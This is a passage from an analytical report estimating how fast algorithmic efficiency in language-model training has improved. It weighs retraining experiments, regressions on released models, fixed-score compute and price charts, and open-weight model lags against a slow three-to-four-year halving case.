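| Patel and Han: model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.24 times | 39 months |
| Patel and Han: datasets, 2019 to 2025 | up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.51 times | 20 months |
| Patel and Han: recipes and datasets together | up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 times | 18 months |

The slow case fits what these experiments measured for model design alone, but not the total with data included. On that total, the compute-halving times in the two language-model experiments were 21 and 18 months at small scale, about twice as fast as the slow case. The Patel and Han figure covers only years after the Transformer's arrival, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain it.

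Together, the model and data gains come to about 15 times, well below the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12 would give. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the efficiency gains do not necessarily multiply just because the effects on scores add, so the combined figure is the one to compare with a halving time.

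*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a much faster rate that implies a halving time of about nine months. This measure is rougher and hard to compare with the others, because training time also reflects tuning to the hardware. Still, it suggests that 18 or 21 months may not be the shortest halving time people can achieve on a small model when they try hard.

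### Extrapolation, data and missing innovations

Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the large totals depend on extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs, which Gundlach and colleagues trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. In their sensitivity test, the total for 2023 ranges from 485 to about 36,000 times when the difference between the two exponents is made 25 percent smaller or larger and the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Even the low end is equivalent to 1.75 times a year, a halving time of 15 months.

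The exponents could be off by that much. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. That would lower the frontier total and support the slow case. The results at 10^15 FLOP need no extrapolation, but nobody trains useful language models at that scale.

Data and post-training are a bigger problem for the slow case. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments and took their threefold allowance from a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the creators of the best dataset in it claimed a tenfold gain. They also left out reinforcement learning and reasoning, but cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times more pretraining compute. In the slow case, a tenfold gain takes 10 to 13 years. Reasoning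 models take more compute to run, and the estimate comes from mathematics and science benchmarks that suit them, but even a third of that gain would equal five years or more of progress at the slow rate.

The best argument for discounting the 12-fold figure is that better data may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so careful data selection helps it a lot, while mediocre text does less harm to a large one. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helps at low compute but stops helping once there is enough compute. But Ho points out that capabilities rose over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do.

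The experiments also cover only a few innovations, with some large omissions. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, far too short to show the benefit of methods for long texts. They included no innovations from after 2023 and assumed that mixture-of-experts gives a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites later estimates of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, both growing with compute. These estimates disagree badly, but either one would make mixture-of-experts a third scale-dependent innovation and undermine the idea that frontier progress since the Transformer has come from many small tweaks.

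Finally, a rate calculated for fixed compute does not predict what researchers would do if compute really were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have favored methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found other methods if compute had not kept growing.

### What a rerun on 2024 to 2026 methods would have to find

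A test of recent progress would compare complete recipes from 2024 and 2026, each with its own data and post-training. To reach the same capability, the 2024 recipe should need only 1.4 to 1.6 times as much compute as the 2026 recipe in the slow case, 8 times as much in the eight-month case, and 100 times as much in the tenfold case. These differences are large, so the experiment would not need to be precise to tell the cases apart.

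Developers already use a suitable method. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of model sizes from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token), below a final model with 23 billion. The company trains a baseline at each size and fits a curve of loss against compute. When it tests a change to the recipe or the data, it calculates

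compute efficiency = (compute the baseline would need for the new loss) / (compute actually used)

and treats anything under 5 percent as noise. Four improvements of 11 percent each, if they multiplied fully, would be enough to use up what the slow case allows for two years.

Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues used models more than a hundred times smaller than that. Patel and Han's largest run, at 10^19 FLOP, would train a model of about 0.3 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A rerun should therefore begin roughly where the existing experiments end. Researchers would still have to extrapolate to the largest models, but over a shorter distance. Beam's final model performed as predicted from its ladder, although the last step, from 6 to 23 billion active parameters, increases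 compute only about fifteenfold if data grow in proportion.

Both recipes would need equally thorough tuning, since a poorly tuned 2024 baseline would make progress look faster than it was. The smaller runs should also repeat their data as often as a full-sized run does. Reflection does this because a small run can otherwise take all its text from the best sources without repeating any, which makes a scarce, high-quality dataset look more useful than it would be at full scale. The final comparison would have to test capabilities that neither recipe's data had targeted, and the compute count would have to include reinforcement learning.

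To support the slow case, the ratio would have to stay near 1.5 at every compute scale tested. If it rose from 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP to 8 at 10^24, progress would be slow for anyone training a small model, but the halving time would be eight months for developers of the largest models.

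## Statistical estimates from released models

Researchers can also estimate a halving time from models that developers have already released, without training any themselves. They need each model's release date, training compute and score. This approach can include models far larger than those in the retraining experiments. But newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two.

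### From a table of models to a halving time

The four models below are invented. Developer A trained the first two at the same time, with the same methods and data.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Score | Score expected from compute alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | January 2024 | 10^23 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A-large | January 2024 | 10^24 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | January 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | 61.5 | 57 | 4.5 |
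| C | January 2026 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 73 | 64 | 9 |

Between developer A's two models, ten times more compute adds 10 points. Five times more compute therefore adds 10 × log₁₀ 5, or 7 points, so model B would have scored 57 with the methods of 2024. It scored 61.5, so the remainder grows by 4.5 points a year. Dividing by the slope of 10 points per order of magnitude of compute gives 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, or a halving time of eight months.

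A 4.5-point error in A-small's score would be enough to change the estimated halving time from eight months to just over three years. If the model had scored 35.5 instead of 40, tenfold compute would be worth 14.5 points and fivefold compute about 10, leaving only 1.4 points a year for better methods. The other three models don't show which estimate is right, because compute rises fivefold every year among them and any assumed effect of compute fits their scores equally well.

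### The baseline for 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and his colleagues applied this idea to loss instead of a benchmark score. They collected about 400 models and could use 231 of them, released between 2012 and 2023, for which they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. Their starting point was a known scaling law, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D rise. They added the assumption that each parameter and each token becomes more effective with time:

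L = A / (N × e^(n·t))^α + B / (D × e^(d·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. A, B, α and β are constants. The original scaling law also has a term for the loss that no model can remove, but the preferred version leaves it out because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

The effective number of parameters doubles every ln 2 / n years, and the effective amount of data every ln 2 / d years. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up, and the doubling times combine as

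1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

T_C is the doubling time of effective compute, which is also the halving time of the compute needed to reach a given performance. The published parameter values give growth rates of about 0.06 per year for n and 0.9 per year for d. At those rates, parameter efficiency doubles in about 12 years and data efficiency in about 9 months, and together they halve the compute needed in 8.7 months. Ho and his colleagues refitted the model to many random resamples of the data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

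The estimate of total progress is much more reliable than its split between parameters and data. Neither yearly effect is statistically significant by itself. Resamples with a larger gain from parameters have a smaller gain from data, so the sum stays fairly steady. The method also cannot be used to separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data.

Other equations gave similar results. The team compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's 2026 review lists a wider interval for the same study, recalculated with updated data, of 1.5 to 64 times a year, or a halving time between 2 and 21 months. None of these intervals reaches 36 months.

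Some of the measured gain may come from longer contexts, which let newer models use more preceding text when they predict a word. The team roughly estimates that this could have lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithmic progress did. If the measured gain includes all of this effect, removing the full 60 percent would lengthen the halving time to about 21 months, still well short of three to four years.

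The estimate is best read as a historical baseline because it covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI also warns in its summary of the study that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

### Unequal software quality across laboratories

The baseline equation assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, which implies that every laboratory in 2023 had equally good algorithms and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this assumption is false and can bias the estimated rate of progress. Developers learn from small experiments how good their methods are before deciding how much compute to use, so hidden differences in quality may be correlated with differences in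 compute or data.

The bias can run in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to data, and algorithmic progress looks too slow. But a laboratory with better methods may scale up less because it can already beat its rivals with a modest training run. Scaling then looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to time, which makes algorithmic progress look too fast.

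Whitfill simulated this using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, and set the true growth rate at 45 percent a year. The method estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed quality varies between laboratories.

To judge the size of the real bias, he compared exponents. The 2024 study's exponent for data, β, is about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and are therefore free of this bias, give about 0.37. The rate of progress is a yearly effect divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting the total rate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, compared with three to four years in the slow case. A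 factor of 4.3 to 5.7 would produce the slow case.

This is the most serious challenge to the baseline, but the ninefold figure is weak evidence. Whitfill calls it a first pass and says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason is that about 80 percent of the models with known compute in the 2024 study lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which the data can hardly distinguish a steep scaling law from a shallow one. The exponents also describe different quantities, because the experimental one applies to the loss above an irreducible floor while the preferred fit has no floor, although adding one barely changed its exponents.

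Whitfill recommends experiments, or comparisons in which compute varies for reasons unrelated to algorithm quality. Models of different sizes from one developer come close to the second option because they share methods and data.

### A slope from each model family

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the slope from such families. Ho and his co-authors at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind first needed one score for models that had taken different tests. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

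score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and a how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50 percent. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so it does not build in any trend.

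They then applied the equation C = k log F + b, with natural logarithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama, Meta's series of open models, each of which had four models, enough for an estimate. Holding k at that value, they calculated b for each model at the frontier of capability and measured how fast b rose. They left out distilled models, whose compute figures do not include the larger model they learned from. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain.

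| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |
| Average slope | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6 times |

The central estimate of about 6 times a year corresponds to a halving time of just under five months. A rise of 0.297 a year is more than a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With a halving time of three to four years, b would rise by only 0.03 to 0.04 a year at the average slope.

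The rise in b is the rise in capability minus k times the rise in the logarithm of compute, so a larger k leaves less for algorithms. Extending the pattern in the table, the slow case would need a slope k of about 0.3, nearly twice the average and 1.5 times the LLaMA 2 slope. The average would have to be far too low for that to be right, but twelve models from one company are little evidence for a slope that the method applies to every frontier developer. The team also distrusted the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 and could not explain it. Without that family, the central estimate would be 4 or 5 times a year.

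Other choices gave different rates:

- Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Including distilled models gave about 5 times a year. The interval for the yearly rise in b then ran from 0.0 to 0.5, which includes no progress at all.
- Taking k from all models with known compute, whatever their family, gave 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5.
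- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40.

The estimate of 2.7 times is probably too low. When one line is fitted to all the models, the newer ones have better methods as well as more compute, so the slope includes some of the algorithmic progress. The regression includes the date to avoid this, but compute and date move together, as they do for models A-large, B and C in the invented table, so small irregularities determine how much of the improvement is attributed to each.

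The team also tracked the best models trained with nearly the same compute at different dates, a check that does not need a slope. Across 19 overlapping ranges of compute, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the rate consistent with the slow case at the average slope. However, selecting the best models in each range tends to exaggerate the trend, and most ranges contained fewer than ten models.

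Benchmark scores may also rise because developers train for the tests. To check, the team compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading laboratories publicize with estimates from benchmarks they do not. The publicized benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. If real, it would equal less than half a year of the measured rise in b.

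### Published intervals and the slow case

The next table converts the main intervals into efficiency gains per year, for comparison with the 1.19 to 1.26 times of the slow case.

| Estimate | Central gain per year | Interval or range | Longest halving time in the range | Includes the slow case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss, original interval | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 14 months | No |
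| Language-model loss, updated data | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 21 months | No |
| Image classification | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 | 25 months | No |
| Capability scale, slopes from Llama families | 6 times | 1 to 50 | about 33 months | Borderline |
| Capability scale, slope from all models | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 | 87 months | Yes |
| Capability scale, ordinary regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 | 4 months | No |
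| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 | 12 months | No |
| Pool of four estimates | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | 20 months | No |
| Anson Ho's judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | 12 months | No |

Only the capability estimate that takes its slope from all models clearly fits the slow case, and it is also the one most likely to understate progress. The LLaMA 2 estimate is borderline. Its lower limit rounds to 1, but the underlying figures give about 1.3 times a year, at the edge of the slow case. The image-classification estimate uses much the same method as the language-model baseline, and its interval of 4 to 25 months is also below three years.

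These intervals mostly measure the scatter of the data under one set of assumptions, so they understate the real uncertainty. For example, the range for Tadepalli's pool of four estimates comes from a weighted average of the estimates' own margins of error and doesn't account for how far apart the estimates are. One of the four, the scale-independent gain from the retraining experiments, is only 0.09 a year in natural-log units, far below the pooled range of 0.42 to 2.02.

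Ho's 2026 review addresses the disagreement more fully. He thinks the evidence is poor and says Whitfill's objection could be devastating to his own 2024 study, but he keeps his guess of tenfold a year because separate approaches all point to gains of several times a year. His guess is higher than most published figures, partly because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, which existing estimates capture badly. His 80 percent interval leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of anything slower than twofold a year, so on his view the slow case is unlikely but possible.

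The approaches are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Several rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and those that use benchmarks draw on many of the same models. The same is true of the fixed-capability charts behind Scher's estimate. An error in the compute figures would affect every estimate that uses them.

Ho also gives an example that depends on fewer assumptions. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. We can estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed for the same score from how MMLU scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models. The estimate implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Even a factor of 2 a year compounds to 32 over five years, against about 3 in the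 slow case. The comparison covers only one exam and one pair of models, and developers had five years to adapt their training data to questions of this kind. But for the slow case to hold, these distortions would have to account for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Slowdowns inside a long average

A single rate fitted to a long period can hide a recent change almost completely. Suppose the halving time was eight months for ten years, then rose to 42 months, the middle of the slow range, for the next two. A straight line fitted to models spread evenly over all twelve years would give a halving time of about 8.5 months. The slowdown would raise the estimate by only about two weeks, far less than its margin of error.

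A break test checks whether a model fits the data better when its rate of progress can change at a given date. In their 2024 study, Ho and his colleagues compared halving times before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every one of these dates, but the difference was usually small, and it was clear only for 2017. This is evidence against a slowdown after the Transformer arrived, though the team described the test as too weak to rule out smaller changes, and it cannot detect changes after 2023.

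The capability scale covers later models. An automated search for a break in the trend found one in April 2024, after which frontier capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. However, in simulated data with no change, the search still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. Capability also rises when training runs grow, so to find slower algorithmic progress, researchers would have to run the test on b, after removing the effect of compute, and look for a fall from about 0.3 a year to 0.03 or 0.04.

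Rolling windows can also detect a slowdown, without assuming a single break. Researchers fit the rate of progress to two years of models, move the window forward by a few months and fit again. In the slow case, the estimated halving time would climb from under a year to more than three years as the older models dropped out. However, short windows make the estimates less precise. If models released at the same time typically differ in efficiency by a factor of three, and the slope is already known, it takes about 20 models with known compute to distinguish the eight-month case from the slow case over two years. A one-year window needs about four times as many, and uncertainty about the slope raises both numbers.

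Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on thousands of open models (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). They used four periods, one ending in June 2024 and the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. For each period, they drew a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute that about 98 percent of models fell below, and checked what share of the next period's models scored above it. If methods had not improved, that share would have stayed near 2 percent.

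The share stayed within two percentage points of that level on four of the six benchmarks, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. The main exception was competition mathematics, where scores kept rising at the same compute. A single quarter is too short to rule much out, since even an eight-month halving time would move the curve by only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested 2,400 other open models released up to March 2026. Outside mathematics, nearly all the best results still fell below the old curves. A year of progress at the eight-month rate would have moved each curve by almost half an order of magnitude, so some of the best new models should have scored above the old curves.

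For those benchmarks, this is better recent evidence for the slow case than any of the pooled estimates. However, leading closed models play little part in it, and a curve set by the top 2 percent of heavily tuned models is hard to beat. The measured gain also depends heavily on the test. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3 to 94 percent on the mathematics benchmark over the whole dataset, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Part of both gains may come from training later models of the same size on more text, which uses more compute. Because this applies to both tests, it does not explain why mathematics improved so much more.

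## Charts of what a fixed level of capability costs

A regression on released models can only be as accurate as its estimate of how much scores rise with compute. A simpler chart avoids that estimate by fixing a score and plotting, over time, the least training compute that any developer has used to reach it so far. The line drops whenever a model reaches the score with less compute than any before it, and its average slope on a logarithmic axis gives the speed of catch-up progress.

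In the slow case this line is nearly flat. Over two and a half years, the compute needed for a fixed score would fall by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. On a vertical axis covering three orders of magnitude, the line would drop by 6 to 8 percent of the axis's height, compared with more than a third in the eight-month case and five-sixths in the tenfold case.

### The least training compute for a given score

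Scher drew these charts for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute estimates come from Epoch AI, with a few corrections. At each threshold on the index, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

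| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 times |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
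| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |

The median is 16 times a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher's headline figure of about 60 times is an average of the logarithms, with weights chosen by judgement. Without the last row, the same weighting gives only about 25 times, so the median is the better summary. Even the slowest row implies a halving time of under four months. Scher's overall estimate is about 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

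One critic objected that two inefficient models drive the result. Many people believe that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. A line that starts at such a model drops steeply once a more typical competitor reaches the same score, even if algorithms have barely improved. At the threshold of 45, for example, Grok 3 came first, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. But when Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell only to 44 times and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong but still considered the method unreliable.

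Restricting the data to the most reliable compute estimates lowers the median to 13 times a year. One line in that version, for a score of 10, falls by only 1.15 times a year, slower than the slow case. That line is based on two models released nine months apart. Ho and his co-authors used almost the same method in an appendix to their 2025 paper on benchmark scales. They found falls of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and also distrusted the method.

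A chart of minimums follows the most extreme models, including those with wrong compute estimates. A few such errors led an early version of Scher's analysis to give rates such as 200 times a year. The minimum also tends to fall as more models come out, even if methods stay the same. If the estimated compute for a given score varies between models with a standard deviation of a factor of three, going from 10 models to 50 lowers the expected minimum about 2.2-fold. Over two years, that would make the slow case look like a fall of about 1.8 times a year, which is a large distortion but still far below 9 or 16 times a year.

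Reasoning models add another upward bias. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored about 50 with reasoning and 41 without. A developer can therefore reach a threshold with less training compute by using more compute on each answer. Later developers also had more opportunity to train for the benchmarks in the index.

Scher made a prediction that would distinguish the cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that by September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The slow case implies at least 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above that interval. The critic forecast about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the two disagreed much more about the method than about the likely result.

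### What prices would do in the slow case

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but they publish their prices. A price chart also fixes a score and plots the lowest price at which any model reaches it. Cheaper chips lower this price even when algorithms don't improve. Suppose that chips deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that running a model becomes more efficient at the same rate as training one. In the slow case, algorithms improve efficiency by a factor of 1.19 to 1.26 a year. Multiplied by the 1.49 from chips, this makes the price of a fixed score fall by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9 each year.

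| Case | Yearly fall in price | Price in two years of work that costs $100 today |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.8 to 1.9 times | $28 to $32 |
| Eight-month | 4.2 times | $5.60 |
| Tenfold | 15 times | $0.45 |

The cost of running a model need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training it. Training compute grows with parameters times data, while the compute per generated token depends mainly on the number of parameters. If a better method halves training compute, and developers shrink the model and its data equally, the number of parameters falls only by a factor of the square root of two. On that assumption, a compute-halving time of three to four years makes running a model only 9 to 12% more efficient each year, and the price falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

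Developers can also shift costs between training a model and running it. A small model trained on far more text than usual takes extra training compute but is cheap to run. Better serving software lowers the price without changing training. Reinforcement learning can raise the cost of running a model. Epoch AI explains that it lets models solve harder tasks largely by making good use of longer outputs, and users pay for those outputs every time, whereas the cost of training is spread over all users.

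### Thirteen times cheaper a year

In *The plunging price of thought*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, the analysis uses the cheapest way to reach that score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, rather than the average price customers pay. It excludes the cost of people checking the answers.

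*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. In the slow case, the cost would still have been about $0.12.

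The rate at which prices fall varies with the task and with time. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and two years later the rate had slowed to a factor of 4.7. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competition brings the price down. Distillation could produce the same pattern, since other companies can copy a capability only after someone has achieved it.

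Subsidies could also make prices fall faster than costs, because investors cover losses at many AI companies. But if costs fell by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year, as in the slow case, while prices fell by a factor of 13, then prices fell more than 300-fold relative to costs over three years. Subsidies and shrinking profit margins are unlikely to have caused that alone. If the slow case is right, a more plausible explanation is that the efficiency of running models improved faster than the efficiency of training them.

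### Removing hardware and competition

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the technical part of the price decline. It multiplies archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models write so many of them. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, from prices per token, that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score chosen.

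They fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and the logit stretches scores near 0 and 100 percent so that a straight line fits better. The price at a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main version drops every model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

To reduce the effect of profit margins, they repeated the fit with open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, they then divided the decline by 1/0.7, or 1.43, using an estimate that chip costs for a given performance fall 30 percent a year.

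| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| The same, without cheaper hardware (90% interval) | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 times (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All open-weight models, without cheaper hardware (90% interval) | 0.85 times (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.9 times (1.0 to 3.6) |

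The third row gives the paper's estimate of about 3 times a year for algorithmic progress, close to the eight-month case. Both intervals in that row lie slightly above the slow case. Both intervals in the last row include it, and the central estimate for GPQA is a decline in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers optimize for speed or for other abilities, which makes their models look inefficient on these tests. That is a good reason to use the best-value models to estimate the lowest cost of a capability. But selecting only those models exaggerates the trend, so the true rate may be somewhat below 3.

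The rate also depends on the difficulty of the target. Before any correction for hardware, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. The decline for the lowest range is about what the slow case predicts.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a later study of the whole market, also found a rate near the slow case. It matched 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, with estimates from 1.4 to 2.4 depending on the treatment of measurement error and the choice of benchmarks. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

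Like the market average, the lowest price per token fell slowly. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, it fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and among those above the 75th percentile, by a factor of 2.3. The slow case's factor of 1.8 to 1.9 lies between these figures.

This is the best price evidence for the slow case, but it leaves out the important savings that come from using fewer tokens. If a new model reaches the same score with a tenth as many tokens at the same price per token, the work costs a tenth as much. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and cannot test its 13-fold figure. List prices also exclude discounts.

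Nearly all of the decline that Zhu measured came when new models entered the market. Prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year, so anyone who tracks a single model's price will see a nearly flat line however fast the field is moving.

A chart with a fixed score also leaves out models that can't reach it, and on many hard tasks older models could not have succeeded at any cost. If new methods mostly make such tasks possible, and do little to make already solvable tasks cheaper, the chart will understate progress. The choice of score can matter a lot even when older models could reach it. On the same exam, the rate was 31-fold at one score and 1.7-fold at another.

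### How long a follower needs to catch up

In the slow case, a developer whose training compute stays fixed at a tenth of the leader's current amount would take more than a decade to match today's leading model, because it would need a tenfold gain in efficiency.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models trailed by two to six months at release, including Llama 3.1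 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's task time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the real gap in ability.

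Even ten months is far from ten years, but this does not refute the slow case, because followers' compute also grows. The time needed to match today's leader is

lag in years = log₁₀ R / (a + g)

where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, a is algorithmic progress in orders of magnitude a year, and g is the growth of the follower's own training compute in the same unit. The next table uses R = 10. Its middle column assumes that the follower's compute grows fivefold a year, as training compute for frontier language models has.

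| Case | Compute stays fixed | Compute grows fivefold a year | The same, with a fivefold saving from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 to 13 years | 15 months | 5 months |
| Eight-month | 2.2 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 7 months | 2 months |

Growth in compute removes most of the difference in predicted lag between the cases, and distillation removes most of the rest. A follower that distills the leader's model benefits from the leader's training compute without counting it as its own. The fivefold saving in the last column is illustrative, but with a saving of that size the predicted lag is a few months in all three cases, so the observed lag is very weak evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress.

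Whether distilled models should count depends on the question. Scher includes them because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. They also belong in estimates of how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. But they are misleading in a forecast of the frontier, because the leading developer has no stronger model to copy.

If compute did not grow and nobody used distillation, a 93-day lag in the slow case would mean that the follower had trained with about 4 to 6 percent less compute than the leader. If compute grew fivefold a year, the leader's advantage could be about 1.6-fold in the slow case, 2-fold in the eight-month case and 2.7-fold in the tenfold case. Reliable compute figures for both developers would therefore help distinguish the cases, as long as the follower had not relied on distillation.

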